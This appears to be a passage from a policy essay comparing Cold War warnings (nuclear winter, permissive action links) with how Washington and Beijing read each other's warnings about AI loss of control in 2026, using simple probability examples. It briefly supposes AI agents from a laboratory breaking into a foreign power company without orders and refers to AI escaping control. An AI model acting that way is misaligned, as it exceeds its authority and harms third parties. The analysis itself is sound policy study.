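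A sender could try to show the danger without revealing its own capabilities by testing systems that the rival already has. Tests on a model that anyone can download reveal nothing about the sender's best work, and the rival's engineers can repeat them the same week. But these models are usually less capable than the sender's best ones. If the worrying behaviour appears only in its newest system, the sender can't prove the danger without also showing how far ahead it is.

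## What happened when Cold War rivals warned each other of shared dangers?

In the early 1980s, American and Soviet scientists warned that a nuclear war could wreck the climate for the winner as well as the loser. Twenty years earlier, American officials had told the Soviet Union about locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Neither message required the sender to reveal its best weapons, so both were easier to share than a test result from an unreleased AI system would be.

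### The nuclear winter finding

The idea of nuclear winter came partly from research on Mars. Spacecraft data from the early 1970s showed that Martian dust storms heated the upper atmosphere and left the surface much colder. In 1981, a group of American scientists began studying whether dust from a nuclear war could have a similar effect on Earth. A year later, Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from burning cities and forests could matter too. The American group, which included the astronomer Carl Sagan and was known as TTAPS after its members' initials, published its results in *Science* in December 1983.

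The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a now-declassified interagency assessment, gives the main figures for TTAPS's standard case, a war of 5,000 megatons with about a fifth of the explosive power aimed at cities and industry. In this scenario, fires put 225 million tons of sunlight-absorbing smoke into the atmosphere. For more than a week, much of the Northern Hemisphere lost over 95% of its sunlight. Within about a month, the average land temperature fell from 13°C to roughly −17°C, and stayed below freezing for about three months.

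Carl Sagan suggested that 500 to 2,000 warheads might be enough to cause a nuclear winter. If so, a country that destroyed its enemy's whole arsenal in a surprise attack could still ruin itself.

The American government already had a check on the finding from scientists with little reason to welcome it. Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, finished an internal study in August 1983. Its researchers found that a war with about 6,300 warheads could cut sunlight by 90% or more and cool the middle of continents by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive account that Portside republished as *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024). They listed many unverified assumptions but judged their results to be in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS. Edward Teller, Livermore's founder, looked for ways to refute the theory but eventually wrote that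 nobody had ruled it out.

Two members of TTAPS worked for NASA and, according to Unredacted's *Weekend Read* (2022), came under institutional pressure not to present their work. Sagan had described the theory in a Sunday newspaper magazine on 30 October 1983, almost eight weeks before the *Science* paper. Reason's *Nuclear Winter*, by an American sceptic, treats that article as part of a media campaign for a nuclear freeze and disarmament. So some Americans discounted the warning because of the politics of the people giving it, before the Soviet Union was much involved.

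### The Soviet confirmation

Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, put the mathematician Vladimir Aleksandrov to work on nuclear winter in 1983. Aleksandrov had learned climate modelling on visits to the United States, where he used one of the fastest computers of the time, and had brought home versions of an American climate model. A Soviet scientist attended the review of the TTAPS draft in Boston in April. By August, Aleksandrov's group had a report ready for a conference in Erice, Italy, which was unusually fast for Soviet science.

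Aleksandrov's report extended TTAPS by using a three-dimensional model, which could show how temperatures varied across the globe. TTAPS's model had only one dimension, altitude. Aleksandrov's model gave a drop of about 40°C over the United States, compared with TTAPS's maximum of about 30°C.

Scientists from the two countries met often over the next year. The CIA's list includes a satellite television link between Washington and Moscow in November 1983, a joint symposium in Washington in December, and meetings at the Vatican, in Leningrad and again in Erice in 1984. Aleksandrov also testified before a US congressional subcommittee. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016) describes these contacts as the one area where relations had begun to warm. Michael MacCracken, who worked on the Livermore study, remembers the governments as "rather hostile".

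### Why Washington discounted it

American intelligence analysts concluded in December 1984 that the Soviet work was mainly for "external political purposes". They thought Moscow wanted to convince Western scientists, then the Western public and finally Western leaders that the United States had too many nuclear weapons and needed no new ones.

They had evidence for this beyond the obvious motive. Soviet scientists admitted errors in private and repeated the same conclusions in public. They had assumed about 700 million tons of smoke, at least twice TTAPS's estimate, and treated it as absorbing all the sunlight that reached it. The Soviets also resisted checks that a sender confident in its result would normally welcome. Their scientists turned down proposals to run the American and Soviet models on the same data. American scientists asked for measurements from the Soviet Union's own atmospheric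 nuclear tests and received none, and senior Soviet officials had apparently blocked joint experiments.

The Soviet government's requests also made its warnings less credible. Its campaign blamed the United States for the arms race, while Moscow opposed agreements that would have deeply cut its own large missiles. A sender would ask only its rival to disarm whether or not it believed in nuclear winter.

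The analysts' most important objection was that the Soviet study was "more replication than verification", because it used American models and American data. In the running example, if a second 80/10 test with unrelated errors also raises an alarm, the rival's estimate goes from 0.67 to 0.94. But if the second team has borrowed the first team's assumptions about smoke, its alarm adds little, because it may repeat the first team's errors.

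The CIA wasn't a neutral judge, and it acknowledged that a few Western scientists considered the Soviet research original and independent. A 2025 report by the American National Academies also states that scientists in the two countries began studying the effects of nuclear war independently. That may be true of the broader subject, but the record of Aleksandrov's visits makes it hard to accept for the 1983 model.

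Washington's analysts gave little weight to the Soviet confirmation of nuclear winter, but they did not conclude that the theory was false. They noted that even if the early research was wrong by a factor of ten, the cooling could still badly damage crops in some areas.

Later accounts have been less careful. In *The Kremlin's Pipe Dream*, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service attributes the theory to the KGB and warns that Russia plans to revive it. The British writer Matt Ridley quotes a Russian defector, Sergei Tretyakov, who said he had been told that Soviet scientists knew the theory was "completely ridiculous". This is second-hand, and it conflicts with the 1984 assessment. American analysts who were looking for Soviet propaganda traced the ideas, data and models almost entirely to the United States. Moscow exploited the theory, but the contemporary record doesn't support the claim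 that Moscow invented it.

### What the leaders made of it

Velikhov said he had personally briefed the Soviet foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the general staff. The CIA believed such briefings had taken place but did not know what the three men thought. It expected no change in Soviet nuclear forces, partly because the science was not yet convincing and partly because Soviet leaders saw no response to nuclear winter in America's own weapons programmes. If the analysts were right about the second reason, Soviet leaders were judging the American warning by American conduct, much as a rival might doubt an AI warning from a state that keeps racing. But this was the CIA's guess about Soviet reasoning, not based on any Soviet document.

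The evidence that the nuclear winter theory influenced Soviet leaders comes from later recollections. In a Retro Report documentary, the physicist Frank von Hippel says that Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, has testified that nuclear winter increased his concern about nuclear war. But Vitalii Tsygichko, a former member of the Soviet general staff, recalls in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that military analysts discussed severe climate effects years before the American papers. If he is right, the Soviet military learned less from the public warning than Americans assumed.

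The American response is better documented. On 11 February 1985, in a recording used by Retro Report, Ronald Reagan said "a great many reputable scientists" were warning that a nuclear war would have no victor, and he named nuclear winter. A National Security Archive record has him calling it "theoretically possible". In September 1985, a report to the Pentagon, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, raised questions about targeting, strategy and civil defence, though it was not official policy. A 1988 interagency study projected severe disruption to food supplies. American officials took the possibility seriously, but these records don't link it to any decision to build fewer weapons.

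Meanwhile, by the end of 1984, Western models that allowed for the heat stored in the oceans had reduced the predicted cooling from 30°C to around 10°C. That would still be a disaster. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by only about 1°C on average, and crops failed across Europe and the United States the following year. But the smaller number gave sceptics an argument, and Soviet scientists went on reporting the more extreme results, which made them look more like advocates than researchers. Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) attributes the decline in interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science with politics.

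### Telling Moscow about the locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, at first to weapons it kept in Europe. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to hear about the idea and copy it.

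Telling the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons was partly a warning, since it implied that a Soviet officer or a thief might be able to use a Soviet weapon without orders. The United States risked very little by doing so, because it revealed nothing about American warheads and a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. It also had an honest reason to want the Soviets to believe the warning, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would probably have hit America or its allies.

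A suspicious Soviet general might have wondered whether locks on nuclear weapons would slow down his forces in a crisis. But Soviet engineers could design and test their own locks, so they didn't need to trust American devices or motives. The Soviet Union later fitted comparable locks. It is unclear how much the American message contributed, because Soviet leaders already kept tight political control over their nuclear weapons and might have wanted the locks anyway.

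The threshold from the running example, t = L / (L + D), helps explain why credibility mattered so little here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union would lose 1 by locking its weapons and 99 from an unauthorised launch. It should lock them if it thinks there is at least a 1% chance that its existing safeguards will fail. A government that already puts the chance at 20% needs no more persuading about the danger, only an idea of what to do about it.

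Responding to nuclear winter would have required far greater sacrifices. According to the CIA, it would have undermined a Soviet strategy built around massive pre-emptive strikes. And a nuclear winter would happen only if there was a war. Suppose that changing the strategy does 1 unit of harm, a nuclear winter does 100 and the chance of war is 1%. The expected harm from a nuclear winter is then also 1, which puts the threshold at 0.5. The CIA predicted that Soviet officials would demand "exceptionally high standards of scientific proof", as one would expect from a government with a high threshold.

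### Why China and Pakistan were harder

The United States did not repeat its success with the locks. In the 1990s, China asked for help with similar technology, and the Clinton administration refused, reportedly because it feared revealing too much about American warhead design. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but did not share the locks.

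RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes much of the difference to earlier contact between experts. American specialists had a history of engagement with their Soviet counterparts but much less with those in China and Pakistan, which hindered sharing even though circumstances otherwise tended to favour it. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of how states share nuclear safety technology with rivals, adds that the complexity of the technology matters. An official can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complex system requires scientists to teach one another practical know-how, and they need a good deal of trust to do that without giving away secrets.

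According to RAND, American officials also feared that locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, which could increase the overall risk. A lock makes it safer to keep a weapon ready to fire, so a government might respond by taking more risk elsewhere.

Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable Pakistan's weapons. The Soviet Union had avoided this problem by building its own locks. A state that accepts finished hardware from a rival has to trust the parts it can't inspect, even if the rival is sincerely concerned about accidents.

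### How far the comparison reaches

| Message | What the sender gained if believed | Who could check it | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear winter research, to Moscow | A Soviet Union less willing to start a war | Soviet modellers, though they relied on American data | Publicised it, with no known change to its forces |
| Soviet nuclear winter research, to Washington | Fewer American weapons | American scientists, though the Soviet work was poorly documented | Discounted the Soviet work and continued its own |
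| The idea of PALs, to Moscow | Less risk of an unauthorised launch | Soviet engineers, by building a lock | Later fitted similar locks |
| PAL technology, for China and Pakistan | Less risk of an accident or theft | The recipients, if they could take the devices apart | Received no locks |

The senders in the first row were scientists, not the American government, which shared some of their concern but kept building weapons. Like an AI laboratory that issues a warning, the scientists did not set their government's policy.

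Four known messages are too few to support a general rule, and governments may have sent others in private that failed or remain secret. Causation is uncertain even in the known cases. Retro Report's documentary goes from Gorbachev's concern about nuclear winter to the December 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, but the two governments had many other reasons to sign it.

A rival in 1983 also needed much less convincing than a rival that doubts AI could escape control. Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and both governments had tested hundreds more. Soviet officials had been saying in public for over 20 years that a nuclear war would be an unprecedented disaster, so nuclear winter added to a danger they already recognized.

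Scientists did not settle the nuclear winter argument either, although they understood the physics better. Much of the argument was about how much smoke would rise and how long it would stay up, which researchers could study by measuring large fires. Yet the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* reports that scientists still tend to divide by employer. Those at universities and civilian laboratories generally expect severe climate effects, while those at the American weapons laboratories have criticised these findings.

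## How do Washington and Beijing read each other's AI warnings?

The American and Chinese governments have so far exchanged mostly statements about AI, whereas the scientists who argued about nuclear winter could compare climate models. Officials on each side have an obvious reason to discount the other's statements. American warnings come from a country that limits China's supply of advanced chips, and China is trying to catch up when it calls for caution.

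### What each government says about losing control

Chinese policy documents discussed loss of control over AI well before the incidents of 2026. In September 2024, a national standards committee published the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI systems might one day gather resources for themselves, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. Two months later, Xi Jinping and then US president Joe Biden agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz.

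Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). When he met Trump again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he asked both countries to coordinate against safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", as Xinhua reported in the official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

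Trump's remarks during the same visit are harder to interpret. According to VOA, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He also told NBC that he and Xi agreed that at least a minimum of limits would be good. When the interviewer asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong report *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI* (張, 2026).

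In American government documents, "super intelligence" or "SI" now means AI in general. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) traces the usage to Trump's dislike of the word "AI". So an American official who talks about "SI incidents" may not mean superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

These statements are cheap talk, so they should not change a careful listener's beliefs much. Xi's words may deserve slightly more weight because Chinese regulators and laboratories also hear them and could act on them. But neither president has said how likely he thinks a loss of control is, and neither has publicly offered to slow down.

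### An American warning, as Beijing heard it

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development on safety grounds in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said that pacing it globally would require cooperation with China. According to an Associated Press story that ABC News published as *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he also said that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on sales of the most advanced chips. He described China as "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities".

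China's Foreign Ministry replied on Monday, 14 September, that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and complained that it was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Both criticized Amodei's motives and his plans for China. In the passages that ABC News quotes, neither the ministry nor the newspaper denied that AI could escape control, and ten days later Xi went to the White House and asked for safeguards against that risk.

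The running example shows how much a suspicion of this kind can cost a warning. Suppose a Chinese official starts at 0.2 and believes that Amodei has seen evidence as good as the 80/10 test. If the official also thinks there is an even chance that Amodei would have written the essay whatever he had seen, then

posterior = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.55) ≈ 0.29

The essay has a 0.9 chance of appearing if the danger is real and a 0.55 chance if it isn't. The official would reach a 0.5 probability that the danger is real only if they thought there was at most about a 12% chance that Amodei would have written it either way.

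A warning ought to be more believable when the sender also asks its own industry to slow down. In the earlier illustration, a sender that knew AI was safe would lose by proposing a mutual slowdown. But if chip restrictions keep China from catching up during the pause, the slowdown might reduce the American payoff by only 1 instead of 3, and the proposal would be worth 2 − 1 = 1 to the United States even if there were no danger. A Chinese official can therefore conclude that an American who thought AI was safe would like Amodei's plan as much as one who feared it.

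Amodei may well have meant what he wrote. A pause does little for safety if the other side uses it to overtake, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, so an American who feared AI would also want the restrictions. His proposals fit both explanations, and years of chip controls have led officials in Beijing to favour the unflattering one.

Chinese officials could also listen to Trump, who, unlike Amodei, sets American policy. On the day the Foreign Ministry replied, Trump wrote on social media that "We are leading China, and all others". He had also argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States.

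### How widely Chinese officials share the suspicion

A Chinese ministry and a state newspaper have both described American warnings as a means of containment, which makes this an official line in Beijing. It is much less clear how many officials privately believe it, and a newspaper that writes for effect is poor evidence of what a government thinks. Other people with ties to the state talk differently. The day after the Foreign Ministry's reply, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two governments should build up a dialogue on AI because there was "a growing need" for cooperation.

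Chinese spokespeople raise the same complaint about American coalitions. In November a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about an AI declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries. According to *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), a report of the briefing by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles around it, but she did not dispute any claim about risk.

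New US chip restrictions gave the suspicion fresh support. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese companies had been getting around the older rules by renting computing power in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The new curbs could therefore affect well over a third of that computing power if the United States enforced them fully.

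A government that feared a Chinese AI accident would want to limit China's access to chips, and so would one that only wanted to win, so these rules don't show that American fear of AI is insincere. But because of them, a Chinese official who hears Washington warn that AI is dangerous usually hears at about the same time that China should have less of it.

Some Chinese observers allow that Washington may have no single plan. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing recognised that American agencies had "different practices" and was showing patience while the United States decided what it wanted. If officials in Beijing share this view, they might read Amodei's essay and the chip rules as the work of people with different aims, which would make the essay somewhat more credible than if they saw both as part of one strategy.

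### A Chinese warning, as Washington heard it

American officials were dismissing talk of AI danger long before Xi's remarks, and they first targeted other Americans. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That October David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit itself, through "fear-mongering". Less than a year later, China's Foreign Ministry used the same word about Anthropic's chief executive. Sacks thought the company would profit at the expense of smaller American firms, while the Chinese critics thought the United States would profit at China's expense.

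Sacks has also argued that the United States cannot verify Chinese commitments on AI. This objection applies more to an agreement than to a warning. Even an American official who was fully convinced that AI was dangerous could refuse to slow down on these grounds, because in Roussel and colleagues' model a state must fear AI far more to pause while its rival is racing than to pause when it knows the rival has stopped.

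A suspicious American has further reason to doubt Xi's warnings because China appears to be behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips. A proposal for a mutual slowdown is weak evidence of danger when it comes from a state that is far behind. Xi has asked for communication and coordination, not a slowdown, but an American official might expect him to ask for one next.

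Chinese companies also release many of their models for anyone to download, and a developer can't recall a model once others have copied it. Beijing's encouragement of this doesn't prove that Xi's concern about losing control of AI is insincere, though Americans might question it. Chinese officials may not be worried about today's open models, and China, with fewer chips, relies on wide adoption to compete. American officials also can't consistently treat open release as proof of insincerity, since in September Bessent called for more American open-source models to counter China's.

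Trump's own objection is mostly about what the US would lose by being cautious. If officials think that losing the race to China would be three times as bad as the disaster, the threshold t = L / (L + D) is 0.75. An alarm from the 80/10 test would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.2 to 0.67, so they would keep racing even if they trusted it completely.

An outside observer can't easily distinguish a government that disbelieves a warning from one that believes it but thinks it would lose too much by stopping, since both keep racing. The two governments' replies give some indication. Beijing's reply to Amodei was mainly about his motives, while Trump's reply to calls for regulation, from Xi or from American companies, is mainly about losing the lead. If these replies reflect their reasoning, better evidence of danger might do more to help an American sender persuade Beijing than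 to help a Chinese sender persuade Washington.

Washington also sends warnings. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in his interview on 20 November, Bessent described Chinese AI models as "dangerous", said that people were using them in cyberattacks, and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. These remarks concern misuse rather than loss of control, and they follow the reasoning of Tan's saviour's trap. A Chinese listener who accepted the warning in full would learn that the United States intends to race.

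### Talks led by the trade negotiators

American and Chinese officials talked about AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions. Neither government published any shared finding about the technology.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments created the current AI dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23. China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), an official's explanation of the results, names Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the leaders. The two sides held a first round during the talks and agreed to meet again by the end of November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. AI is item seven of ten in the ministry's text, after tariffs, coal, investment, farm goods and banking, and it takes up three sentences. Xinhua's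 *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is standard diplomatic praise.

Putting AI under the trade negotiators has a drawback for a sender, because officials who bargain over tariffs are used to treating the other side's claims as bargaining positions and may treat a warning about AI the same way. Bessent is also an awkward messenger because his department helped draft the November chip curbs, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. But Bessent and He are senior enough to put evidence in front of the people who decide whether to race, which many scientific exchanges can't do.

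Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then announced the dialogue and the channel separately. Their accounts match closely for September but hardly at all for November.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the September dialogue | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "SI" | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "AI" |
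| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control | Bessent: no major military operation without a human involved | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |
| Limits on AI | Trump: he and Xi both favour a minimum | No mention in the official report of Shenzhen |

The evidence for the military understanding is Bessent's statement to CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this, and the Chinese account mentions no military limits. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would have to decide, for example, which operations count as major and whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation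 as a whole.

Xi may have agreed to it, and Chinese officials might have left it out because the armed forces wanted no public limit or because the conversation was vaguer than Bessent made it sound. This matters to a persuader because an American official who treats Bessent's account as evidence of what Xi believes is relying on another American official.

### An alert that nobody has defined

On 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the next round would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he mentioned a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents and told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

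Public statements don't make clear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The missing definition of a serious incident matters most for persuasion, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the two sides agree on a list of incidents that each must report, and that in any year such an incident has a 60% chance of happening if racing is dangerous and a 15% chance if it isn't. A rival at 0.2 responds as follows:

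| What the rival hears | Estimate of the danger |
|---|---|
| An alert in the first year | 0.50 |
| Nothing for one year | 0.11 |
| Nothing for two years | 0.05 |
| Nothing for one year, if the sender reports only half of its incidents | 0.16 |

An alert is just enough to make this rival slow down. But the rival expects an alert only 24% of the time, so a channel that works as promised will usually be silent, and that silence will reassure the rival. A worried government that wants its rival to stay worried would have to accept this when it agreed to the channel.

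Random gaps in reporting don't weaken an alert, but they make silence less reassuring. If a sender fails to report half of its incidents at random, an alert still raises the rival's estimate of AI risk to 0.50, because the omissions reduce the chance of an alert by the same proportion whether the risk is high or low.

A loose definition of a serious event does more harm. Suppose the sender can decide after an event whether it was serious, and also reports minor events to frighten its rival. The chance of an alert might then rise to 70% in a dangerous world and 40% in a safe one, and an alert would raise the rival's estimate that the world is dangerous only to 0.30. Agreeing in advance on a list of serious events would prevent this.

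Bessent's stated aim of preventing misunderstandings is also hard to achieve because a denial may not be believed. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company. An American official would want to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered it, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. If the company had already noticed the break-in, the message should therefore do little to change Beijing's view of whether it was ordered. A message sent before the company noticed would be much more convincing, because an attacker would be unlikely to announce its own attack. But the sender would have to discover the break-in before the victim did, which OpenAI failed to do in the Hugging Face attack.

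Even then, the alert would need supporting evidence, such as the agents' logs, which could expose how the laboratory's systems work. American officials already accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI, so they would probably be slow to share such evidence.

### Has either government changed its mind because of the other?

The public record gives little sign that official evidence from one side has changed the other's views. Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting and the Commerce Ministry's account of the first round mention no test results, incident reports or research supplied by either government. The governments could have shared evidence privately, and an official persuaded by an American briefing might not say so publicly.

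China's concern seems to have come largely from elsewhere. Its framework warned of loss of control two years before the September dialogue, and Chinese officials can also draw on the Shanghai tests of Chinese models. Foreign evidence probably contributed, since the framework's drafters could read Western papers, but it reached them through open publication rather than diplomacy.

American concern about AI has followed events in the United States. AI governance had gained urgency by September, according to ABC News, and American technology leaders were calling for cooperation with China to avoid the worst outcomes. The incidents that alarmed them most visibly came from American laboratories. When the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked Congress after Shenzhen to pause advanced AI development, she was responding to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer, not to Xi.

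Trump's remarks shifted a little. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, and in November he told NBC that a minimum of limits would be good. Xi's arguments might explain the change, but so might the summer's incidents, pressure from American executives or the wish to say something friendly about his host. It is unclear whether Trump's estimate of the danger rose, since he did not say what the limits would be and opposed global regulation on the same trip.

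Both governments have acted as mildly worried governments would. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two evenly matched states with risk estimates between 0.08 and 0.44 would each pause if sure the other would too, and race otherwise. Such governments would praise human control, set up talks and keep racing, but so would governments that weren't worried at all and wanted to look responsible. Telling these cases apart would require seeing how each government responded when the other offered a slowdown it could verify, and neither has made that offer.

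Some proposals would bring more evidence into the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or widen a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". Gilad Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion piece on what the dialogue should cover next, that the two sides should discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This resembles Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices and could lead each government to run the other's tests on its own models.

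Washington and Beijing set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Their teams had worked through the agenda, participants and topics in several rounds of preparation, partly online. Neither government appears to have published an outcome yet.
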